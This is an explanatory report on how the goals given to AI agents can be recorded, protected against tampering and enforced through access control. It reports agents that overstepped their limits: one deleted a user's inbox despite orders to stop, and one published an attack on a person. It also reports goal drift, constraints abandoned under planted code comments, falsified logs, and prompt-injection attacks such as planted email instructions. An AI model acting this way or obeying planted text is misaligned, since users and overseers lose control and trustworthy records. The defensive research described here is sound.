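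Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the file that the agent's anonymous operator later released. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not "stand down" when it was right, and not be "an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Near the end, the agent was invited to update the file and asked to tell the user when it did.

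Nobody has established who wrote the combative lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added or changed. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a language model's work. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and the possibility that the agent's own edits made it combative, and he thinks a mixture of the two is most likely. The case therefore shows that the agent had permission to rewrite its instructions, but not that it did so.

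A copy of the file before and after each edit, with a note of whether the agent or the operator had saved it, would have settled most of this. Shambaugh had only the agent's activity on GitHub and the operator's account. That account is unclear at the crucial point, where the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no provider held the whole history.

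Short messages can also change a goal. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This removed a check on what the agent published, and a record that contained only SOUL.md would not have shown that change.

#### Planted instructions

An experiment shows the effect of planted text more clearly than the EchoLeak case does. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models as coding agents, using code comments that argued against a constraint in the system prompt. The agents readily gave up constraints that conflicted with security or privacy, but were much harder to persuade to give up constraints that protected them. An attacker with permission to edit the code could therefore invent a security problem to persuade an agent to ignore a legitimate instruction.

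Such a comment changes the agent's behaviour without changing the goal its principal gave it. The record should list the comment as material the agent read, not as a new version of the goal.

#### The lost "don't action" instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces an agent's history with a shorter summary to make room in the model's context. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that Willison preserved. Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing and had sent three increasingly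 blunt orders to stop by 6:03. The agent carried on, and she ended up running to the computer.

Yue's explanation is plausible but not certain. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and told another user she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The summary would show whether her instruction had survived.

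In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on her case. They gave an inbox and a similar instruction to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them.

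The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so repeating it reduced deletions but did not prevent them entirely.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses with more capable models on longer tasks. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping or adapting the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. The losses varied greatly by model, with Claude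 Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. The missing rules do not explain why some agents began to cheat, because those agents began before the first compaction.

The same researchers examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These figures come from a language model's labels, which put the loss across all instructions at 19%; a second model's labels put it at 24.5%. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can use its own files to recover which features it has to build, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the payments folder" may exist only in the conversation. The instructions most likely to disappear are therefore often the ones a person harmed by the agent would want to cite.

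Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of constraints in all three settings they tried, and the models' choices on test questions complied with the constraint at least 93% of the time. Such a list is close to a goal record that the agent can read.

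### Which version was in force

To judge an action, an investigator needs the instruction that applied when the agent acted. If the firm numbers versions in the order in which people with authority approve them, the version in force at any time is the highest-numbered one that has both taken effect and reached the agent.

Suppose paper prices rise and Okafor wants to raise the monthly limit from $400 to $600. She may spend only $500, so the finance director, who controls her budget, approves version 2, to take effect on 10 March at 14:00. The software delivers it to the agent at 14:05. The table shows three alternative orders, each for $550 and each the only paper purchase that month.

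| Order placed | Approved limit at that time | Latest version delivered | Limit in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | $400 | 1 | $400 | $150 over |
| 14:03 | $600 | 1 | $400 | $150 over the agent's limit, but within what the firm had approved |
| 14:10 | $600 | 2 | $600 | Within the limit |

The 14:03 order broke the only limit the agent had, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it. But the firm had already agreed to spend that much, so it would struggle to show a loss. The 13:50 order would have been over the limit even if the agent had received version 2 at 13:45, because the new limit applied only from 14:00.

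Late delivery is more serious when the change is a restriction. If the finance director had cut the limit to $200 at 14:00 and the agent had placed a $300 order at 14:03, the agent would have followed the last version it had received. The deployer would then have to explain why delivery took five minutes. Yue's orders to stop raise the same problem. Her screenshot shows when she sent them, but not when, or whether, the software passed them to the model. "Reached the agent" should mean that the text was in the model's input, which the software can log, and not merely that a server had saved it.

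Numbering the versions keeps an old instruction that arrives late from being mistaken for the current one. In July 2025, the restored instructions were the last to reach Grok, but xAI had already withdrawn them, so they were not in force. A change also takes effect only if the person who made it had the authority to do so. If Okafor had entered the $600 limit without the finance director's approval, version 1 would have remained in force and the 14:10 order would have been $150 over its limit, even though the agent had done as she asked. The firm's complaint would then be about Okafor, or about software that accepted a limit she had no power to set.

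An instruction the agent received stays in force even if compaction later removes it, because nobody with authority has withdrawn it. The deployer therefore cannot rely on the summary as a new agreement. By Yue's account, her agent was still under an instruction to wait when it deleted the emails.

### When behaviour moves and the goal does not

An agent can also depart from its goal even when its instruction remains unchanged in the context. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then traded shares for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal, none of which directly ordered it to change its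 goal.

The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds on four models. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its one and only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

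The forceful prompt worked less well when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the polluting stocks it had bought earlier. Arike and colleagues suspected that models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Replacing the earlier history with filler of the same length mostly reduced drift, which counts against the idea that models drifted simply because the instruction was too far back. The direct evidence for copying was weaker, and most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

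Newer models drifted much less in the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 runs per model, with almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered after the handover. The record for an agent that takes over from another should therefore include the history it inherited as well as its instructions.

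An agent that follows its recorded goal at first may depart from it later. In the tests of coding agents, violations of the system prompt tended to increase over time, particularly when comments in the code contained repeated arguments against it. A deployer who checked the agent against its recorded goal only in the first hour could miss most of the violations.

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the goal changes. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions, without telling it that anything had changed. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Under the version-in-force rule, all of these models had received the new goal and were bound by it.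 The test does not show whether a dated message announcing the change would have worked better.

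## How a record is protected against alteration and omission

The $550 paper order at 13:50 on 10 March broke the agent's $400 limit because the $600 limit only began at 14:00. Anyone able to edit the record could make the order look authorised by changing "14:00" to "13:30". Software cannot reliably stop a person who controls the database from doing this, but it can make the record tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect the change afterwards.

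### Chaining the two versions of the goal

A hash chain ties each entry in a log to all the entries before it. For entry number i, the software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

where H is the hash formula and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on everything earlier. The table shows four entries from the printer-paper log. The hashes are invented and only four characters long, while real ones often have 64.

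| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, 09:15: version 1 takes effect, $400 a month | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 10 March, 13:50: the agent orders paper for $550 | a90b | a90b |
| 3 | 10 March, 14:00: version 2 takes effect, $600 a month | 77d2 | 0b6f |
| 4 | 10 March, 14:05: version 2 reaches the agent | e315 | c8a4 |

Suppose an employee back-dates the new limit by changing the times in entries 3 and 4 to 13:30 and 13:35. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 0b6f for entry 3, but the log still has 77d2, so the auditor knows something is wrong there. The sequence is also suspicious, because an order from 13:50 now comes before a limit dated 13:30.

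An employee who controls the storage can also put the entries in a plausible order and overwrite the stored hashes, after which the chain verifies again. *AuditWeave* (2026) and *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent designs for recording AI systems' work, state this limit. Giving the latest hash to somebody outside the firm makes such a rewrite detectable. If the firm's accountants received e315 on the evening of 10 March, no rewritten chain will match their copy. The accountants can't learn anything about paper or budgets from the hash. It protects only the entries that existed when they received it, and only from later changes, so an edit made an hour earlier would go unnoticed.

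A trusted timestamp gives similar protection. The firm sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. An employee who rewrote the chain on 20 March could get a timestamp for the new version, but it would be dated 20 March. The service does not check whether the firm has submitted another version, so a firm that prepared two chains on 10 March could have both stamped and later present whichever one suited it.

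### Proving one entry without showing the others

An auditor who checks entry 3 against the final hash of a chain also needs every later entry. In a company's log, those entries may contain thousands of other people's instructions. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs.

With four entries, the software hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then computes AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D), and from those the root, H(AB, CD). To prove that version 2 of the goal is entry 3, the firm gives the auditor that entry's text, D and AB. The auditor hashes the text to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with a root that an outsider holds. D and AB are called an inclusion proof, and they don't reveal the text of any other entry.

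Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each the hashes take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. Suppose the printer-paper log grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who has the old and new roots needs one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7. If the old root and that hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

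### Logs that outsiders can watch

Browsers already rely on Merkle trees to check websites. A site's certificate is a signed file in which a certification authority, an organisation that browsers trust, states which public key belongs to the site. An authority might mistakenly issue a certificate for a bank's site to a criminal. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs for these certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse any certificate that arrives without one. The bank can monitor the log and find certificates it never requested, although the log does not stop an authority from issuing them.

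The same arrangement could work for goals. Maria Okafor, the office manager, could watch for versions of PAPER-001 that she never wrote, and a supplier could refuse any order without proof of a logged goal. A dishonest log operator could still show Okafor one list and the supplier another. For certificates, Laurie and colleagues address this danger by treating each log as a trusted third party. People who hold roots from the same log can also compare them.

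The IETF now has a general architecture for such logs, called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how it works:

1. An issuer signs a statement about something, such as a piece of software, and names the subject.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and its own admission rules, which it has to publish in the log.
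3. The service adds the statement to a log that permits no changes or deletions.
4. The service returns a receipt, which anyone with its public key can check offline.

Certificate Transparency is a special case of this architecture. For the office agent, the firm could sign each version of the goal with PAPER-001 as the subject, so a reader could find all the registered versions together. The log may list statements in a different order than issuers signed them, so each version would still need its own number and times.

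In June 2026, SCITT's architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page shows that the specification for SCITT's programming interface was in the final editing queue that summer. The architecture deals mainly with software supply chains. Its use for agents is still only in separate drafts, including one on receipts for agent sessions.

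### Unaltered, true and complete

Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register false statements and leave others out, so a receipt does not prove that a log is accurate or complete. A trustworthy log needs three separate properties: its entries are unaltered, they were true when written, and none are missing. Cryptography secures only the first.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

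Logs can also lose entries without sabotage. The researchers ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, exactly as released, and its logs left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, though they looked orderly. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, for example, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading often fails to detect an altered log. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs as altered, and 10% of the originals. Of three models, the one best at telling the two apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

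#### Numbered entries

If a log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43, a reader knows that one is missing. But if the newest entries disappear, the remaining numbers have no gap and, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out, the hash chain still verifies. To detect the loss, someone outside has to know how far the numbering had reached.

Numbering entries also cannot reveal an action that never went through the logging software. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, places independent observers at the points where agents call a model, use a tool, send each other messages, write to memory or delegate work. Each observer keeps its own count, so a missing entry leaves a gap in that count, but only on channels that an observer covers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) claims to protect only the events that reach it and does not aim for a complete record.

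#### No logged goal, no action

A gate can block any action that has not been logged. In *LogAct* (2026), an agent writes each planned action to a shared log, other components vote on it, and the agent carries it out only if the log contains a decision to proceed. *LogAct* calls these planned actions "intents", but they are the agent's next steps, not the user's goal. A gate for goal records would also have to require every order to cite a version of the goal that is in the log and in force. An agent could still cite PAPER-001 while buying the wrong thing, but every purchase would include a reference to somebody's instruction.

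*No Decision Without a Record* proposes a gate that blocks an action unless its record has been saved. Several published designs instead write the record after the action or let the agent continue when logging fails. These designs keep agents working during an outage, but that is when records are most likely to go missing. With a strict gate, a full disk can stop an office from ordering paper, which is tolerable, but a hospital might reasonably let an agent that handles urgent messages keep working when logging fails.

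#### A record the agent does not write

Comparing the agent's log with a log that somebody else keeps is the best available check on both truth and completeness. Dai and colleagues kept a second log of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, every process the software started and every file it changed. A script then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two logs. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider runs. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

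Recording both the messages and the processes mattered in one experiment, where the software reported to the model and in its own log that a failing test had passed. This false result also appeared in the record of messages, but the record of processes contained the test's real exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

The operator of the second log could rewrite it, but the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls from the stricter test, and they matched the log exactly. Most deployments have no such independent copies. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The tests were small, and their coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes.

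The method does not check the prompts that the agent's software writes, because no second party witnesses them. This is an important gap for goal records, because the second log can show which instruction reached the model but not whether Okafor typed it. A second record of the goal has to start on her side. For example, the firm's chat service could save her message before the agent's software receives it, or email her a copy.

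### What an auditor can conclude

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns these ideas into a test for the claims that companies make about their agents. Before anyone opens a log, the auditor and the company should settle which policy applies, which actions and period the claim covers, which records would decide it and who writes them, and how those records lead to a verdict. For claims about agents, Zhao adds three conditions:

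- An independent record covers the actions.
- Each approval applies to the details of the action, such as the recipient of an email, and not just to sending emails in general.
- The auditor checks completeness separately from integrity.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The rule behind the claim covers emails with attachments. For one such email, the agent's log records a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. In a later variation, the agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, lists four. Zhao calls the unlisted email "undecidable". The agent may have bypassed its own logging, an entry may have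 gone missing, or somebody else may have sent the email from the agent's account.

A better signature would not show that the agent's log is complete. If the claim is that every email the agent sent in March was approved, the log could be identical in two cases. In one, the agent sent only the emails in the log, all with approval. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the second. A single unapproved email can disprove the claim, but supporting it requires a record that would have revealed any such email.

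Zhao holds that even a complete set of records cannot show the intent behind the user's confirmation. The same applies to Okafor's confirmation of the agent's restatement. Zhao's records are invented teaching examples, and nobody has yet tested the method on a working agent.

### How much delay and storage the protections add

*Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports the delay added by its runtime tool, Aegis, which checks every tool call before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of calls were delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds. The user would not notice this, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The record identifies the agent that made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so it would not always lead back to Okafor.

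The paper also reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that software this insecure is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan counted security flaws and did not measure log quality.

In a third set of experiments, the researchers tried to recover information after the logs were gone. They gave each agent's choice of words a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens in the final text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with about 4% at most for other methods. The method might help an auditor find the agent that wrote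 a bad order, but it can't recover a lost instruction. In all three studies, the researchers tested their own tools, each one separately, and never carried out a complete audit.

*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a system for agents on a personal computer. Agents submit their actions to one program, which checks their permissions, numbers the accepted actions without gaps and adds them to a Merkle tree. This took a median of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action. Unlike most other designs, PunkGo requires whoever creates an agent to declare its purpose, but the entries for individual actions have no field for that purpose.

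PunkGo has two weaknesses as a source of evidence. When an agent runs a command, PunkGo records the agent's report without checking it. Anyone with administrator access, usually the owner on a personal computer, could also rebuild the whole log. A shop in a dispute with the owner would have little reason to trust the log unless the owner had regularly sent its root to an outsider.

A second log also takes up space. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, it needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked. The form they used needed 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each copy.

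### Prompts contain private information

The strongest objection to these protections concerns privacy. People tell agents about their health, debts and colleagues, and companies give them prices and plans. If nobody can alter a log, nobody can remove a name from it, and sending copies to outsiders makes the privacy problem worse. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict with privacy law's principle of collecting no more data than necessary, but does not resolve it. Each of the four main replies to this objection makes the record less useful as evidence.

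**Salted hashes.** The firm can put only a hash in the shared log and keep the words elsewhere. Before hashing the text, the software adds a salt, a long random string, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at a short instruction. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has considered the same problem in blockchains, which are shared ledgers that are very hard to edit. Its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) became final in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines list salted or keyed hashes among the options when a firm cannot avoid using the chain. Checking the words requires both the text and the salt, so a firm that holds the only copies can obstruct a complaint by losing either one.

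**Selective disclosure.** *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and lets the operator reveal events one at a time. The operator can use a Merkle proof to show that a revealed event is in the log, but it also chooses which events to reveal. It could prove that version 1 of the goal set a $400 limit without disclosing version 2. Anyone who receives an extract should therefore ask for every version of that goal and have someone other than the operator confirm how many versions there are.

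The firm can keep the full text of the goal and restrict access to named people, such as an auditor or the user who wrote it. This preserves the most evidence, but everyone else has to rely on what those people report. People who can see only a log of hashes can still learn something from it, such as that the firm changed an agent's goal an hour after an accident.

**Deleting the text and keeping the hash.** In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves, and it logs each erasure. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted text. After an erasure, the firm can still prove that it allowed an action at a certain time, but it can't prove what anyone had asked for, which is the evidence a goal record is meant to provide. Other systems delete only the decryption key and keep the encrypted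 text. PPC Land notes that this works only until somebody breaks the encryption.

Users can avoid much of this loss if they receive a copy of their request and its salt. Okafor could then prove her exact words years after the firm had deleted them, because her copy and salt would still produce the hash in the log.

### How long to keep the record

A firm should keep the text of a goal for at least as long as people can reasonably dispute what the agent did under it. Some laws set minimum periods, but the firm also has to decide when its retention period starts.

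The retention period for a standing instruction should run from the last action the agent took under each version, not from the date somebody gave the instruction. If the firm deleted every instruction six months after it was given, it would lose the request of 1 March at the start of September, even though the agent might still be ordering paper under it in November. A complaint should suspend deletion of every version that could bear on it, including those the firm thinks are irrelevant.

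A firm need not keep every part of the record for the same length of time. Okafor's sentence, the system prompt and the amendments fill a few kilobytes and contain most of what the agent was told to do. Saved web pages and stock sheets take up far more space and may contain other people's data, so a firm could delete them sooner and keep their hashes. The firm would then struggle to show that a planted sentence on a supplier's page had caused an order, unless the supplier or an archive still had the page exactly as the agent read it.

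## How a request is turned into limits that software can check

Maria Okafor's $400 limit on printer paper can stop an order only if software compares the order with the limit before the money leaves the account. Intent-based access control makes this kind of comparison by granting an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. Most companies control access by account instead. The office agent's account is allowed to send email because some of its tasks require it, so the agent could also send email during a task that only requires reading.

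### One email, from request to decision

ERROR_0x06 (2026), in *Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)*, describes the basic design: a language model parses the user's request into permissions, and a program checks every tool call against them. Suppose that on Monday 9 March Okafor tells the office agent to "email Friday's minutes to the project team". The parser turns this into a structured task with an action (send an email), an attachment (the minutes of 6 March) and recipients (the project team). Software looks up the team in the company directory, finds three people, and writes five permissions:

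| Agent | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent | Read | Minutes of 6 March |
| Office agent | Attach | Minutes of 6 March |
| Office agent | Send email to | Ana |
| Office agent | Send email to | Ben |
| Office agent | Send email to | Carla |

The program allows a call only when every triple (agent, action, resource) the call needs is in P, the set of permissions. The agent reads the minutes and proposes an email to Ana, Ben and Carla with the minutes attached. That email needs the last four triples, which are all in P, so the program allows it. But the minutes also contain the line "Copy these to Dev at the contractor", and the agent proposes a second email, to Dev. The program refuses this one because the triple (office agent, send email to, Dev) is not in P.

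The line about Dev might be an attack or a real decision from the meeting. The program doesn't have to distinguish between the two, because Okafor didn't ask for such an email. If the decision was real, the agent has to go back to her, which takes some of her time.

The check is deterministic, so the same call and the same permissions always give the same answer, whatever the minutes contain. The parser is a language model that planted text can mislead, so most designs don't let it read anything an outsider could have written. Here it would read Okafor's sentence but not the minutes. ERROR_0x06 reports an overhead of one extra model call per request and about 9 milliseconds per check, but gives no figures for attacks blocked or tasks completed.

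### Purposes and plans

The idea is older than AI agents. Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, attached purposes to data. A shop might label a customer's address for shipping but not for marketing. Anyone who queries the database states a purpose, and the database releases the address only if that purpose matches the label. The stated purpose is the weak point, because a clerk who looks up an address for shipping can still use it for something else.

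Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, argued that an action is for a purpose only if it is part of a plan that serves the purpose as well as possible. They modelled planning as a Markov decision process, which sets out the possible situations, the actions available in each, the likely results, and a score for how well each result serves the purpose. They excluded redundant actions, so a plan for informing the team would include emailing the minutes to Ana once but not twice.

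A list of permissions contains no plan, so a permitted action can still serve the wrong purpose. The five permissions cover a file and three addresses, so every triple would match even if the agent sent the minutes to the right people with a covering note that misreported a decision. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that at least 82% of the attacks their policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as the body of a message, which fixed rules cannot evaluate.

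A check on purpose alone has the opposite weakness. Sending the minutes to Dev might well help the project, so a model could reasonably judge that the email serves Okafor's goal. But an action can be relevant to a task without being authorized, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their example, the agent may use a trusted directory to find an approved recipient's address, but if a document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, following it would be a new disclosure that needs its own approval.

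### What the research systems derive

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built Conseca, an early system of this kind. For each tool, a model decides whether the task needs it, limits the arguments the agent may pass to it, and writes a reason in plain language. The model sees only the request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of email addresses. In the main security test, the researchers planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

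A fixed policy fails when the agent learns what it needs only partway through. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model rewrite the policy as results arrive. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ counts as a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions like this one, checks the condition. Dropping Carla from the recipients is a narrowing, which takes effect automatically. Adding Dev is an expansion, which needs approval. Only 6% of updates in one set of tests were expansions.

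Task Shield, described in *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024), derives a list of the user's instructions but no permissions. A model scores each proposed step from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each instruction. The system then applies a lenient test of relevance, blocking only steps whose scores total 0.

Three systems from 2026 set these limits in different ways. Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of calls. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) turn each request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the company's standing permissions but never widen them. In *Trident* (2026), one model plans, a second reads untrusted text, and a third writes the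 task's policy within limits that an administrator has already set. The user can approve a single call outside the task's policy, but not one outside the administrator's limits.

Most of the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. In the table, "attack success" means the share of attacked runs in which the attacker got the result they wanted.

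| System | What it derives | Who approves | Benchmark | Security | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Limits on each tool, with reasons | The user, optionally | 20 computer tasks | Refused the planted request in all but one kind of task | 12.0 of 20, against 14.0 with no policy |
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments, updated during the task | The user or a preset rule, for expansions | AgentDojo; ASB, with ten scenarios | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%; from 70.3% to 3.9% | Similar with and without Progent |
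| Task Shield | A list of the user's instructions | Nobody | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 47.69% to 2.07% | Under attack, rose from 50.08% to 69.79% |
| Sapien | Permitted sequences of calls | Nobody | AgentDojo; Toolathlon, with 108 longer tasks | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks; 62–85% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 than with no policy; within 4% on the full Toolathlon set |
| Zhu and Wang | A certificate of permitted actions and bounds | A person, for high-risk actions | 176 invented cases; separate runs with language models | No unsafe action completed in the model runs, but 9–27% of attack or mismatch cases left an unsafe draft | 44 of 102 harmless cases without review, the same as with no certificate |
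| Trident | A policy for the task, within the administrator's limits | The user, for single calls | AgentDojo; ReplanInject, with 45 tasks | Attack success of at most 0.1%; 3.4–4.8%, with every request granted | Under attack, 64–84%; 54–74% |

These figures don't support a ranking. Shi and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but their undefended agents fell for 39.9% and 47.69% of attacks respectively. Shi and colleagues had excluded two of the benchmark's attacks, which may explain part of the gap. The Sapien figures come from a harsher test, in which the researchers assumed the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would still allow the attack. Results also depend on the model. In the Trident tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence.

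The choice of tasks may matter more. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have a plan that depends on what the agent reads, so a system that fixes its limits at the start does well there. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of tasks where the plan usually does depend on that content, and retests Progent on it. When every policy update was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded 7.0% to 41.8% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.6% on AgentDojo. CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any data, let no attack through but completed fewer than 10% of ReplanInject tasks.

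Some requests rely on another person's words for part of the goal. If Okafor tells the agent to "do what Jane's email says", Okafor's sentence contains almost no limits, and *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate Okafor's intent from an attacker's. Three ReplanInject tasks were of this kind, and between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on them succeeded when the user granted every request. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it in once the agent has fetched the named source. The goal record for Okafor's task needs both the original sentence and a copy of Jane's email, with a note that Okafor chose the email as a source of instructions.

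Limits can also come from sources other than the user. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes building short-lived permissions from the user's intent, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the running environment, with each source controlling particular fields. *ActGov* (2026) combines the minimum permissions for the task with general security rules, and uses a model only to extract facts, such as where an argument came from. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement by taking the trusted intent from the organisation, the agent's role and its developer, and checking the user's request against it. That would catch an employee who asks the office agent for colleagues' salaries, whereas a policy built from the employee's own request could catch it only if the firm's standing rules already forbade it.

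### Intent tokens and transaction tokens

A firm's own software can look up the firm's policy, but an outside service usually cannot, so several Internet-Drafts propose sending the limits with the request. Two of these drafts, both individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted, put the word "intent" in a signed token.

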